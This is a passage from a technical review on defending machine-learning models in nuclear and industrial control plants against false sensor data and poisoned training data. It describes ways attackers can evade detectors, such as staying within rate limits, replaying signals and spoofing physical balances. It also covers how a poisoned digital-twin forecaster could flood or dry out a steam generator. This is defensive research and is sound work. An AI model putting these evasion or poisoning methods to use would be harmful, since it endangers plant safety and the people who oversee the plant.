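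Both sides treat human review as very important. Jackson Harter of Idaho National Laboratory told Cowboy State Daily that AI gets a draft perhaps 70% to 90% of the way, and that the expert "really [has] to examine it". But review takes time that automation is meant to save. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) estimated that AI could save 58% of the cost of screening maintenance work and 99% of the cost of planning it. Planning costs $7.79 million a year for each reactor unit. The estimated saving of $7.72 million would leave about $70,000, less than many engineers' salaries, for all the planning work people still do, including checking the model's work.

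## Checking inputs and hardening models

Engineers can review a model's advice but not every sensor reading behind it, so software has to check the readings before the model uses them. Engineers can also change the model so that false readings do less harm. How well either approach works depends largely on what the attacker knows about it.

### Limits on single readings

A range limit rejects any reading *x* outside *a* ≤ *x* ≤ *b*. A rate limit rejects a reading that has changed by more than *r* since the last one. Both checks can run on the smallest controller and stop crude falsification, but an attacker who can guess the limits can stay within them. If a water temperature may change by 1 °C a minute, an attacker can move the reading from 310 °C to 295 °C in 15 minutes without exceeding the rate limit.

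Each sensor needs its own limits on how fast its readings may change. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) worked out the fastest plausible change for every signal in a simulated chemical process. The values differed by a factor of about 5,200, partly because the signals measure different quantities. The limits must also allow every change a healthy plant can produce. After a reactor trip, the neutron count drops sharply within seconds, so a tight rate limit would reject true readings when operators most need them. Flagging a suspicious reading is safer than replacing it with the last accepted one.

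### Physical balances

A balance check compares several readings through a law of physics. Suppose 100 kilograms of water a second pass through a heat exchanger and leave 20 °C warmer. Warming a kilogram of water by 1 °C takes about 4.2 kilojoules, so the water gains

100 × 4.2 × 20 = 8,400 kilowatts

and the fluid on the other side must lose nearly the same amount. If an attacker lowers the outlet reading by 5 °C, the calculated gain falls to 6,300 kilowatts and the two sides no longer agree. The attacker could restore the balance by raising the flow reading to 133 kilograms a second, but that would contradict the speed of the pump, so the pump readings would need falsifying too.

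*PIA* (2026) describes a detector for water networks that deliberately uses this effect. A software agent proposes several overlapping relations for each component, and a fixed program checks them. Learned detectors mostly track the largest swings in the data, such as daily demand, which hide small manipulations. These manipulations are easier to detect in a relation that demand does not affect. Some attacks that other detectors barely registered scored 10 to 100 times the alarm threshold on this detector.

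Patel, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostics Using Nuclear Plant Cyber Attack Analysis Toolkit*, tested a balance check on a reactor simulator. They used conservation of mass and energy to estimate the flow of feedwater into a steam generator, and flagged errors above 1%. They then ran nine attacks that falsified the water level and the feedwater flow by up to about 10%. The check caught all nine within 17 seconds of the start of the run. Four of the attacks tripped the reactor, after 91 to 159 seconds. However, they chose the false values at random and did not try to satisfy the balance. The evidence on false alarms is also thin, since the baseline was 70 seconds of steady operation at full power.

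The same study tested a check that recognises sensors by their characteristic noise. It worked in most cases but failed when the false signal included noise like the simulator's own, which is a very simple adaptation.

Balances cannot check quantities that a plant does not measure. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites an audit of the SWaT water-treatment recordings in which rules mined from the data flagged only 13 to 16 of 36 attacks. The rest affected stages without meters or stayed within normal noise. Every balance also needs a tolerance, because equipment loses heat and instruments err. With a 5% tolerance, the attacker in the heat-exchanger example could shift the outlet temperature by 1 °C unnoticed. *BALLAST* (2026) mentions a detector built on conservation laws that still works when its hydraulic parameters are 15% wrong. This makes it easier to maintain as pipes age,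 though a check that tolerates wrong parameters may also miss some wrong readings.

### Spare sensors

If three thermometers read 310, 311 and 295 °C, software can use the middle value, 310. If an attacker falsifies one reading, the middle value stays between the two true readings, even if the attacker knows the rule. The guarantee fails once two readings are false. Patel and colleagues found a similar limit in their sensor-validation method, which was slower than the other methods but always right unless the attack hit every channel at once.

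They also suggest keeping a small set of "unhackable" analog sensors for the mass and energy balances. This is good advice because malware cannot reach an instrument with no digital electronics. But "unhackable" is too strong, since radio interference or heating the probe can falsify an analog signal. Extra sensors also cost money to buy and calibrate.

### Authenticated readings

The keyed codes that protect archived records can also protect live readings sent to a model. If the code also covers the time of the reading, the receiver can reject replayed readings. An attacker on the network who understands the scheme but lacks the key can do little except block messages.

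An authentication code protects a reading only if it is added before an attacker can alter the reading. Dahm and colleagues note that most field instruments in nuclear systems are analog, so a code can be added only after a converter has digitised the signal, often in the controller. In their tests at Purdue University's PUR-1 reactor, they assume the attacker has reached the controllers. A compromised controller would attach a valid code to a false reading. Authentication therefore helps most when a separate device close to the sensor adds the code.

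### Detecting false data at Purdue

Physical watermarking tests whether readings are current without giving the sensor a cryptographic key. The controller adds small random variations to its commands, and software checks that the readings respond to them. A replayed recording would not match because it reflects earlier variations. However, the variations make control less efficient, and an attacker who can see the commands and simulate the process could add the expected response to false readings.

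*A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (Dahm, Theos and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect attacks without altering the process. In its scenario, an attacker makes operators believe that PUR-1 has shut down while it is still at high power. The team built the attacks by splicing recordings of real shutdowns into recordings of steady operation. A neural network trained only on normal data predicted the neutron count five seconds ahead from the last 30 seconds of eight signals. An alarm sounded if the average error over 5 or 60 seconds was too large.

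The detector flagged about 80% of the falsified seconds. Most of the misses came at the start of each attack, before the false power began to fall, and the detector caught every attack once it fell. It wrongly flagged under 1% of normal seconds, with a rate of 0.8% on the main set of normal data, or about 29 seconds per hour.

The team then used fixed rules to separate false data from equipment faults in the flagged moments. The table shows the share of flagged moments that broke each rule.

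| Signals falsified | Neutron count disagrees with its rate of change | Rate of change disagrees with rod movement | Rod position disagrees with rod movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron count | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Count and rate of change | 0% | 24.5% | 0% |
| Count, rate and three rod positions | 0% | 24.5% | 94% |

When the team falsified the rate of change along with the count, the rule that had caught the simplest attack raised no alarms. The other two rules rely on signals that report whether each control rod is moving, and the team never falsified those. An attacker who also replayed those signals from the same recorded shutdown would probably trigger none of the three rules, because all the signals would come from one real event. The study assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the detector.

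Dahm and colleagues argue that an attack small enough to escape detection need not matter if it is also too small to do harm. This is not reassuring, because the detector has no access to the true values. It measures only how far a reading is from its own prediction, and a concealment attack can keep that distance small even when the readings are badly wrong.

### Replayed signals and unfamiliar attacks

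Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025), in *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*, studied the opposite deception, in which PUR-1 shuts down but the readings still show steady power. In one to six of nine signals, they replaced readings from a shutdown with 20 seconds of steady readings repeated five times. To detect the replays, they trained an autoencoder on full operating cycles and then fine-tuned it on recordings of reactor trips. A second stage identified the false signals by comparing each signal with its expected behaviour during a trip, and it correctly marked at least 95% of the length of every replayed signal.

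At the chosen alarm threshold, the autoencoder correctly classified 96% to 98% of the time steps in the attacked recordings and wrongly flagged 3% of normal time steps. A slightly higher threshold reduced false alarms only to 2% and lowered accuracy on the single-signal attack from 96% to 88%. A much lower threshold flagged 35% of normal operation. Vasili and colleagues had results on attacked data when they compared thresholds, but a plant would have to choose one using normal data alone.

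Replaying more signals did not make the attack harder to detect. This is only weakly reassuring, because the three rod-movement signals again kept their true values in every case, and the attacker repeated old data without trying to adapt it to evade the detector.

The models' near-perfect scores in the live-reactor trial were for kinds of events they had seen in training. Dahm and colleagues also tested an unfamiliar combination of false data on two other channels and a simultaneous flood of network traffic. The first of their three classifiers, which separates normal from abnormal operation, missed 361 of 1,540 abnormal records but raised no false alarms. The second recognised the flood perfectly. The third, which separates false data from other malfunctions, labelled all 7,522 records it received as false data, 5,981 of them wrongly, so operators relying on it would have treated every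 malfunction as an attack.

The word "live" applies fully only to the floods, which were real network traffic. The team made the false data by editing recorded signals, and the attacker had no access to the models.

### Argonne's sodium loop

Argonne National Laboratory runs a test loop of hot liquid sodium that imitates conditions in a sodium-cooled reactor without nuclear fuel. Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure*, took 30 days of data from 214 of the loop's sensors and setpoints. They altered copies of the data in 15 ways, each at five strengths, and tried four detectors on every altered copy, for a total of 300 experiments. They scored the detectors on the same scale as the backdoor scanners, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

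| Detector | What it looks for | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Change-point detection | Abrupt statistical shifts | 0.785 |
| LSTM network | Unusual sequences | 0.636 |
| Dependency analysis | Broken relations between sensors | 0.621 |
| Autoencoder | Poor reconstruction | 0.580 |

The autoencoder did little better than guessing on Argonne's attacks, although Purdue's did very well on its own. The two scores measure different things, but the difference in attacks probably explains more of the gap. Purdue's replay showed steady power during a sudden shutdown, an obvious contradiction. Argonne's attacks included changes at 1% of full strength and a slow loss of sensor precision that resembles ageing. The loss of precision was the hardest to detect, with a score of 0.592. Stronger attacks were often no easier to detect, and in two scenarios they were slightly harder.

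The paper reports its results inconsistently. It gives the number of scenarios as both 12 and 15, and it describes coordinated attacks as the easiest to detect, at 0.739, even though it reports 0.903 for attacks that break physical relations. Its averages are therefore better treated as rough guides.

Blakely's 2026 study controls false alarms more carefully, setting each of 11 detectors to go off on no more than 0.1% of normal records. It compares them on the simulated chemical process and on a real sodium facility. At moderate severity on the simulator, the older statistical methods caught everything in six of seven kinds of disturbance, while the neural networks reached a detection rate of 0.89 or better in only two. At the sodium facility, detection rates fell unevenly and the neural networks did worst, so a simulator cannot show how often a detector will catch an attack at a real plant.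 It can still help a plant choose a detector, because the ranking was similar on both systems.

Neither study tuned its attacks to the detectors. Blakely acknowledges this and says that an attacker would be stronger than the one tested if they queried the detector or did as much damage as possible while staying below its detection threshold.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training adds altered inputs to the training data, with the right answers attached. In its ideal form it looks for the weights *w* that minimise

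Σ max (*y*ᵢ − *f*(*x*ᵢ + *δ*; *w*))²

where the maximum is over all changes *δ* up to a chosen size. In other words, the model trains on the worst change to each example. Nobody can usually compute the true worst case for a large network, so engineers use whatever an attack program finds. The model learns to resist that program, and may or may not resist a different one.

Anthi and colleagues added a random 20% of the most damaging altered records to the training data and retrained their power-grid detectors. The random forest then reached an F1 score of 0.76 on altered records and the decision tree 0.80. They reported improvements of 2 and 11 percentage points, respectively, but the random forest had scored 0.57 under the worst attack, so the figures do not all refer to the same comparison. The decision tree improved significantly in only about 30% of the attack settings.

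This was an easy test because the same method produced the altered records for training and testing, and the attacker did not respond to the retrained models. Anthi and colleagues caution that adversarial training may not be enough, because it is difficult to anticipate every attack. The detectors also raised many false alarms. Before retraining, the random forest labelled 68% of harmless records as malicious in the test of the most damaging attack. The study does not report false alarms separately after retraining, and a combined score like F1 can improve while false alarms remain far too common for a control room.

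Altered samples can also stand in for missing recordings of attacks. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes adding 112,480 of them to 410,400 normal SWaT records and training three kinds of classifier on the result. The best reached 95% accuracy on the recorded SWaT attacks. This measures detection of ordinary attacks, not of attempts to evade the classifier.

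### Guarantees within a radius

Certified robustness offers a proof instead of a test result. For a given input *x*, the certificate states that

*f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x′* with ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ *r*

so no change of total size up to the radius *r* can alter the model's answer. If the model outputs a number, the certificate instead limits how far that number can move. The guarantee holds against an attacker who knows everything about the model and the defence, which none of the learned detectors above can offer.

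A common method, randomised smoothing, runs a classifier many times on copies of the input with random noise added, and takes the most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the winning answer has a probability of at least *p*, which must be above one half, then

*r* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. For *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

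This kind of radius suits small errors spread over many inputs, but sensor errors are often large and confined to one input. If the readings are z-scores, shifting 100 of them by 0.05 each changes the input by a Euclidean distance of 0.5, which the certificate covers. It does not cover a shift of one standard deviation in a single reading, which is a distance of 1, although a stuck thermometer can easily be that far out. A shift of 0.2 in one reading is well inside the radius, but if the model reads the last 30 values from that sensor and all of them are shifted by 0.2, the distance is 0.2 × √30, or about 1.1, which is outside it.

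More noise widens the radius but obscures differences the model relies on, so accuracy falls. Each prediction also takes hundreds or thousands of runs of the model, which may be too slow for a small controller.

A certificate can instead cover arbitrary changes to a few sensors. Suppose engineers divide 15 sensors into five groups, train a model on each group and let the five models vote. One false sensor can change only one vote, so it cannot overturn a result of four to one. Two false sensors in different groups could. The drawback is that each model receives only three readings. In the heat-exchanger experiments by Roy and colleagues, much depended on the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid, and models without those readings would have little useful information.

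### Altered training settings

An attacker may also change the settings that govern training rather than the data. In the Idaho National Laboratory report *Protecting and Defending against Autonomous Control Systems and Digital Twin Cyber Attacks*, Spirito, Zhang and Hossain (2023) considered five settings of a neural network that forecasts reactor temperatures for a digital twin, including the size of the layers, the number of passes through the training data and the learning rate, which is how far each training step moves the weights. If the learning rate is too high, the error may never settle, and too few passes leave the model undertrained.

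The defence monitors the validation loss, the model's error on records held back from training. When the loss rises above a threshold, software corrects the settings. The fuller design also restores trusted values, alerts staff and can pause training. Plots from the simulations show lower and steadier errors with the correction than without it, but the report gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

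The report describes a careful attacker who changes the settings only enough to degrade the model slightly. Such an attacker could stay under the loss threshold, and the report does not test the defence against an attacker who knows about it. In a second demonstration, the software smooths disturbed sensor readings with a moving average so that they match the digital twin more closely. Smoothing removes erratic jumps but would leave a steady false offset. A plant could protect the settings more simply by comparing them with a signed copy before each training run, which would expose even a tiny change.

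### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Most of these experiments measure how often a defence catches attacks that were not designed to evade it. An adaptive attacker looks for the false readings that do the most damage while keeping the detector's score below its threshold. If a detector catches 99 of 100 random versions of an attack, an attacker with a copy of the detector can try all 100 in private and use the one that passes. A 99% detection rate therefore offers almost no protection against such an attacker.

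In the aircraft-engine study by Arunkumar and colleagues, adversarial training protected the model well against the original attack but far less once the attackers adapted to it. Ozbek and colleagues list stronger adaptive attacks as one area of future work on industrial detectors.

A fair test of a detector would give the attacker its design, its threshold and a copy to practise on, but would rule out anything a real intruder could not do, such as reach every sensor. This much access is reasonable even for an isolated plant, because suppliers and other customers may hold copies of the same model. Testers can also report a second result for an attacker with no copy.

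The testers should set the alarm threshold before the test, using only normal data recorded after training, including start-ups, shutdowns and maintenance. They should try several attack methods against all the checks together, because a reading that gets past the detector may still fail a heat-balance check. They should also confirm that the attack succeeds when it is allowed to change every reading. If it fails even then, the attack program is probably faulty, and the test does not show that the detector works. The most useful result is the greatest physical damage an attacker can do before an alarm, at a stated rate of false alarms.

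### What the defences cost

The number of false alarms depends on how often a detector checks as well as on its false-alarm rate. At a rate of 0.1%, a detector that checks once a minute raises one or two false alarms a day, while one that checks every second raises about 86. At the 3% rate in the replay study, the seconds wrongly flagged by a detector checking every second would total about 43 minutes a day. Combining defences does not remove the problem. False alarms add up if any one defence can raise an alarm, while requiring two to agree reduces false alarms but means an attacker has to fool only one. Comparing different kinds of evidence can help, and *BALLAST* cites a trial in real energy infrastructure where comparing network traffic with physical measurements sharply reduced false alarms.

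Changing a model also means requalifying it, which involves repeating the tests and paperwork that justified its use. Adversarial training produces new weights, so each new attack that engineers add to the training data can require requalification. Blakely points out that a detector moved to a different process also needs retraining and requalifying. A heat balance, by contrast, needs revising only when the equipment or its instruments change, and an engineer can check it with a calculator.

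## What a misled model can do to a plant

None of these defences is complete, so a plant also has to consider what happens when a model produces a wrong output and no check catches it. The damage depends on the size of the error, what the plant lets the model do, and what other equipment stands between the model's output and the process.

### Learned models in a simulated reactor

The most detailed evidence comes from the air-gapped test bed at the Georgia Institute of Technology where Yockey corrupted the training data of digital twins. The test bed consists of a reactor simulator, a PLC, an autonomous control system, a database of training records and a computer for the attacker. Idaho National Laboratory published the full results in the 2023 report by Spirito and Lamb (Patience Lamb and Patience Yockey are the same person).

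The simulator imitates a pressurised-water reactor. Hot water from the core flows through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, called feedwater, into steam that drives the turbine. A steam generator dries out if it gets too little feedwater and floods if it gets too much. Spirito and Lamb were interested in control systems for advanced reactors, but they simulated a conventional one because they knew of no simulator of an advanced design that was detailed enough.

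The control system reads 70 variables every 50 milliseconds and examines them in windows of 100 seconds. It has three learned models, all trained on seven hours of simulated operation:

- A malfunction detector compares all 70 variables with a reconstruction and looks for large errors.
- A classifier uses seven variables from one steam generator to decide whether the plant is running steadily or changing power.
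- A forecaster predicts the same seven variables, including the total flow of water.

The team built a hand-tuned and an automated version of every model, and both worked well before the attacks. The classifiers, for example, were right at least 98% of the time on live data.

The design also included a fourth model to choose control actions, but the team left it out because the actions could be worked out from the other models' outputs. They therefore used the errors in the models' predictions to infer most of what a misled controller would do to the plant.

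The team attacked the training data, the live data and the model itself for two versions of each of three models, making 18 attacks in total. The experiment assumed that the attacker had already crossed the air gap. This attacker was an outsider working at the plant during an outage, who had a wired connection to the control system's network and fully understood its design.

The attack on training data falsified one flow variable. After retraining, the malfunction detectors and classifiers hardly changed, but both forecasters failed badly. The table gives the forecasters' average errors while the reactor was changing power.

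| Forecaster | Time to train | Error before attack | Error after attack | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | 15 minutes | 0.1992 | 5.0167 | Too little flow |
| Built automatically | 20 hours | 0.0138 | 7.1770 | Too much flow |

The attack made both forecasters useless, and the automated one's error grew by the larger factor mainly because it had been so accurate before.

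The directions matter more, because the same false records could have led to opposite accidents. A controller relying on the hand-built forecaster might have added water until the steam generator flooded, while one relying on the automated forecaster might have held water back until the generator dried out. An attacker who did not know which forecaster the plant had installed could not have chosen which accident to cause.

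Yockey suggests that several models working together can limit the effect of an attack on one of them. In this case, the two unharmed models would have given no early warning. The malfunction detector monitors the plant, which was healthy, so it would have had nothing to detect until a controller acted on the false forecast.

The attack on live data falsified the reported position of one feedwater valve. The hand-built detector's error rose by more than 20% for 50 of the 70 variables, and the overall error rose about 2,000-fold. The false data looked like a valve malfunction, so a control system that acted on them could have shut down a healthy reactor.

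Attacks on the models themselves did the least harm, partly because the next retraining tends to overwrite any change. *Cyber Risk Assessment of Traditional and Automated Machine Learning* (Yockey, 2023), from an earlier round of the work, describes altering a malfunction detector so that it treated half of its training data as abnormal, up from 1.7%. Operators would soon distrust a detector that raised alarms half the time.

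### How far to trust the risk ratings

Spirito and Lamb rated each kind of attack as low, medium or high for likelihood and for impact. They rated attacks on live data as high for likelihood because the necessary tools are widely available. They rated attacks on training data as medium for likelihood and high for impact, and attacks on the models as low for likelihood.

These ratings are rough judgements, and they changed within a few months. In May 2023 Yockey rated the live-data attack as low-impact for the automated models and named training data as their main weakness, but by September Yockey rated live data as their main risk. In both versions, "impact" means the model's loss of accuracy, which is a poor guide to damage. The damage depends on whether anyone uses the forecast and for what, and even a small error can matter a great deal if it decides when to close a valve.

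The journal article on the same work, *Cyber threat assessment of machine learning driven autonomous control systems*, says the results prove that neither hand-built nor automated modelling is inherently more secure. One example of each model on one simulated plant is too little evidence to prove this, but the results give a buyer no reason to prefer either method for its security.

Even with full access, the attacker in this study would probably not have damaged the reactor core. Spirito and Lamb expect relief valves, emergency water injection and the other steam generators to compensate for the controller's mistakes. The fuel could overheat only if the attacker also attacked the safety systems. Spirito and Lamb consider a shutdown followed by an investigation the most plausible result.

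### From advice to direct control

Suppose a model overestimates feedwater flow by a fifth. If the model only gives advice, an engineer may waste a morning having someone inspect a working flowmeter. If it raises alarms, operators have to respond within minutes. A missing alarm can be worse than a false one, because operators may take silence to mean that all is well.

A plant can also let a model adjust a valve within limits, say by up to 5% on either side of the setting chosen by an ordinary controller. An attacker who misleads the model can then move the valve at most 5% from that setting, but can keep it there for months. If the model controls the valve directly, it closes the valve as far as its forecast requires, and the water level falls until another system intervenes.

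*Evaluation of Digital Twin Modeling and Simulation*, a Sandia National Laboratories report (Hahn, deCastro and colleagues, 2023), rates the worst consequences of several uses of digital twins on a scale of 0 to 4.

| Use | Rating | Worst consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting maintenance | 0 | Negligible |
| Detecting intruders | 1 | Weaker detection of threats and response to them |
| Control from a remote data centre | 2 to 3 | From a disturbance that affects performance to an accident the plant's design allows for |
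| Autonomous control | 3 | An accident the plant's design allows for, with any release within authorised limits |
| Design and engineering | 4 | An accident beyond the plant's design, with an unacceptable release |

The use of simulations to design safety systems gets the highest rating, even though it may have no connection to a running plant. An error in a simulation could end up in the equipment meant to stop an accident. For example, a corrupted surrogate model used to choose a shutdown limit could make that limit wrong from the first day. Hahn and colleagues point out that designers do not rely on a single model for such decisions and also compare models with experiments and plant data. This is good protection, but it weakens if several design teams use surrogates trained on the same corrupted simulation.

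The rating of 0 for maintenance seems too low. Hahn and colleagues argue that a person always makes the decision and that the predictions cannot affect how safety systems operate. But safety systems contain pumps and valves that also need maintenance. If a model wrongly reports that a standby pump is in good condition, the pump may fail when the plant needs it. Plants have spare pumps in case one fails, but the same model may be wrong about all of them.

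### What a protection system stops

A protection system monitors a few important quantities, such as pressure and neutron count. In a common arrangement, four separate channels measure the same quantity, and the reactor shuts down if any two readings cross a fixed limit. Many reactors hold their control rods up with electromagnets, so cutting the power drops the rods into the core. Because none of this requires a prediction, an attacker who misleads a learned model does not change the limits. The protection system responds the same way whether a cyberattack, a broken valve or an operator's mistake caused the problem.

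Engineers estimate how often such protection will fail with a simple product:

*F* = *N* × *p*

*N* is the number of times a year that the plant needs the protection system, and *p* is the probability that the system fails when needed. If *N* is 1 and *p* is one in 100,000 (both invented figures), the protection fails about once in 100,000 years. If a misled controller pushes the plant to its limits ten times a year, the protection fails about once in 10,000 years, which is still rare but ten times as often.

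The formula also assumes that whatever caused the demand does not make the protection more likely to fail. A false sensor reading can break that assumption.

Suppose a tank overflows at 90 cm and its protection system stops the pumps at 80 cm. An attacker makes a level sensor read 30 cm too low, so the controller adds water the tank does not need. If the protection system has its own sensor, it stops the pumps at 80 cm. If it shares the controller's sensor, it reads 50 cm at that point and leaves the pumps running. The tank then overflows while the display shows 60 cm, and *p* for this attack is practically 1.

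Sharing instruments is sometimes less dangerous. A model can receive a copy of a protection signal through an isolating device that lets nothing back, and the copying leaves the original signal unchanged. If an attacker falsifies one of four channels, the other three can still shut the reactor down. The danger comes from anything that shifts several channels together before the signals are copied, such as a common power supply, a faulty calibration instrument or radio interference with a shared component.

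A model's advice can also weaken the protection system's independence. At Limerick 2, a model correctly flagged bad sensors, but a misled one could flag good sensors or pass bad ones as good. If those sensors also fed the protection system, the model would influence which readings the plant's last defence relied on. An independent calibration check before anyone acts on the advice would prevent this.

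### Harm that stays below the limits

A protection system prevents the worst accidents by shutting the plant down, but an attacker who only wants to stop the plant can use it to cause a needless shutdown. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that stays off for three days loses 72,000 megawatt-hours of output, worth $3.6 million at $50 per megawatt-hour. Shutdowns and restarts also cool and heat thick metal parts, which ages them.

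Equipment can wear out without any measurement crossing a limit. A controller that moves a valve back and forth slightly more than necessary may ruin the valve while keeping the temperature exactly right. Pasikhani and colleagues aimed for this kind of damage on their mixing testbed by delaying messages. An attacker can also cause maintenance to be missed by misleading the model that should warn of wear. A bearing can then wear for months before its vibration or temperature triggers a shutdown.

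A misled model can also reduce a reactor's safety margin without the operators noticing. Operators keep a reactor some distance below its limits to allow for uncertainty, and better predictions let them safely reduce this margin. The University of Texas' *NETL TRIGA Digital Twin* lists smaller operating margins at full power among the expected benefits of a digital twin for the university's research reactor. Suppose the limit on some quantity is 100 and the true value is 97, but a misled model reports 90. The operators believe they have a margin of 10 when they have only 3, and they may raise power further.

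The protection system does not fully solve this problem, even if all its sensors are accurate. Engineers choose its limits by calculating what would happen in an accident, and the calculations assume that the plant was within its normal operating limits when the accident began. If a misled model has let the plant drift outside them, the protection system may act when it was designed to and still be too late to prevent damage. An independent measurement of the margin would reveal the drift, so replacing that measurement with a learned model, instead of using both, makes the plant somewhat less safe.

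### Falling back to a simple controller

Run-time assurance can override a misled controller before the protection system has to act. In this arrangement, a learned controller normally runs the process while a small supervising program checks the state of the plant. If the plant comes too close to a limit, the supervisor gives control to a simple controller with fixed rules.

The supervisor has to switch early enough for the simple controller to recover. If *h* is the level in the tank, *v* the fastest it can rise, *t* the time the simple controller needs to stop the rise and *H* the shutdown limit, the learned controller may continue only while

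*h* + *v* × *t* < *H*

If the tank's limit is 80 cm, the level rises by at most 2 cm a second and recovery takes 5 seconds, the supervisor has to switch away from the learned controller at 70 cm. If the level is normally 50 cm, the learned controller can operate up to 20 cm above normal. With a slower valve that needs 12 seconds, the supervisor has to switch at 56 cm, which reduces that range to 6 cm. Slow equipment can therefore remove most of the benefit of a learned controller.

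The main advantage of this design is that engineers do not have to prove the learned model correct. Hahn and colleagues explain why such a proof may be impossible. A single 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion possible values, and two have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, any of which might make a learned model behave unexpectedly. Engineers can instead prove that the supervisor always switches in time and that the simple controller can recover from any state in which it takes over.

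That proof depends on true readings. If the supervisor uses the falsified level sensor, it calculates with a level 30 cm too low and switches too late or not at all. The supervisor therefore needs its own sensor, for the same reason as the protection system. With separate sensors, run-time assurance protects against a poisoned model, a backdoor and a false reading sent only to the model.

An attacker can also exploit the fallback by repeatedly pushing the learned controller towards the boundary. The plant stays safe but loses whatever efficiency the model provided, and its valves wear faster if control keeps switching between the learned controller and the fallback. Requiring a person to approve each return to the learned controller would limit the wear and make someone ask why the fallback keeps happening.

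Spirito and Lamb recommend that autonomous systems return to a safe state when a model behaves unexpectedly, but they did not test a mechanism for doing so. A reactor's safe state requires cooling as well as shutdown, because the fuel keeps producing heat. The simple fallback controller therefore has to keep the feedwater flowing. Fallback control also does not help with a wrong maintenance estimate, because there is no moment at which a supervisor could switch to it.

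### How often people catch wrong advice

When a model only advises, the person reading the advice has to do the supervisor's job. Many developers rely on this. Xingang Zhao, a nuclear engineer at the University of Tennessee quoted by ANS, says AI should help operators and experts make decisions and humans should use it to keep control. Experiments suggest people often miss wrong answers from a system they have learned to trust.

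In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested 56 engineering students on a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something failed, the students had to find the cause and order a repair. Three groups of 14 had an automated aid that diagnosed the fault, and a fourth group worked without one. The aid was right many times in a row and helped the students work faster, but then it gave a wrong diagnosis.

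Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without one identified the same fault correctly. The instrument readings plainly contradicted the aid, and 11 of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to discover the error but still followed the wrong advice. Students who noticed the error spent longer than usual on each reading. Those who missed it spent no extra time, which Manzey and colleagues compare to looking without seeing.

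This is a problem for a plant that relies on a rule such as "check the sensor trend before you accept the diagnosis". A log would record that the operator opened the trend, but not whether the operator thought about it. However, the students had much less experience than professional operators of how such a system behaves.

Experience only partly protects people from following wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust. An attacker who waited until staff trusted a plant's model would benefit from that trust.

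Explaining a model's advice may do little to protect people when the advice is wrong. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, cites a trial in which accurate AI advice raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased advice came with explanations, the drop was 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Stein also cites evidence that teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that automation had failed to flag, so a second reviewer may add less protection than a plant expects.

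Training seems to work better when people experience failures than when they only hear about them. Plants already train operators on simulators and could add sessions in which a trusted model gives a plausible wrong answer. Designers could also show the readings before the model's diagnosis, so that operators form their own view first. There is little nuclear research to guide such choices. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) notes that discussion of how to present AI diagnoses to operators remains limited.

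A small study with nuclear operators was more encouraging. In *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019) gave two operators a series of simulated leaks of reactor coolant. In four of the six runs the researchers analysed, some displays falsely showed normal conditions. The core had enough cooling in every run. The operators noticed that some indications did not fit their actions, and in one case joked that it could be a cyberattack.

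The operators also said that they normally stabilize the plant before trying to diagnose a problem. They follow written procedures that keep the core cooled. These procedures may protect a plant against a false diagnosis because the first steps do not depend on knowing the cause. But automatic safety systems also acted during the runs, so the outcome was not due to the operators alone. The study tested only one crew, with two people instead of the usual five or so, and it used false displays rather than advice from a learned model.

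### Why attack the model at all?

A sceptic could argue that isolation and an independent protection system already provide enough security. To mislead a model inside an isolated plant, an attacker must first have gained a foothold there, as in the Georgia Tech scenario. That attacker could try to send a valve a false command or physically damage the pump, rather than corrupt a forecaster and hope that a controller closes the valve as a result. These direct attacks are quicker and more predictable, and they work in plants with no learned models.

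If the attacker targets the model anyway, the protection system limits the consequences. Spirito and Lamb expected a shutdown rather than core damage, and Hahn and colleagues rated autonomous control 3 instead of 4 because they assumed an independent safety system remained in place. On this view, a plant with limited money should spend it on locks, staff checks and controls on removable media before it buys defences for its models. Those priorities suit a plant whose models only give advice and whose protection system has its own sensors.

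The argument that attacking the equipment directly is simpler is much weaker when the attacker can reach the model but not the equipment. An intruder in the office network or a dishonest employee at a model supplier may be able to corrupt a model that advises the engineers but have no way to operate the plant's equipment.

Simple sabotage is also easier to recognise than a misled model. A broken pump or an unexplained command leads to an investigation, and the plant may find the intruder within days. A misled model leaves a record of ordinary decisions, by staff and control systems, that seemed correct at the time. Blakely and colleagues cite Stuxnet as malware that caused physical damage while staying undetected for long periods. Its developers could have destroyed many centrifuges at once, but they chose to wear them out slowly and hide the cause. An attacker with the same aim might prefer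 to corrupt a maintenance model, because staff would then cause the damage themselves by leaving worn parts in service.

The delay between corrupting a model's training records and seeing the effects also helps the attacker. A contractor who corrupts the records during an outage may be gone for months before the plant retrains its model and acts on its output. By then the access logs may no longer exist, and nobody may connect a worn pump with a contractor's visit the year before. The same delay gives the plant time to find the corrupted records if someone checks for them.

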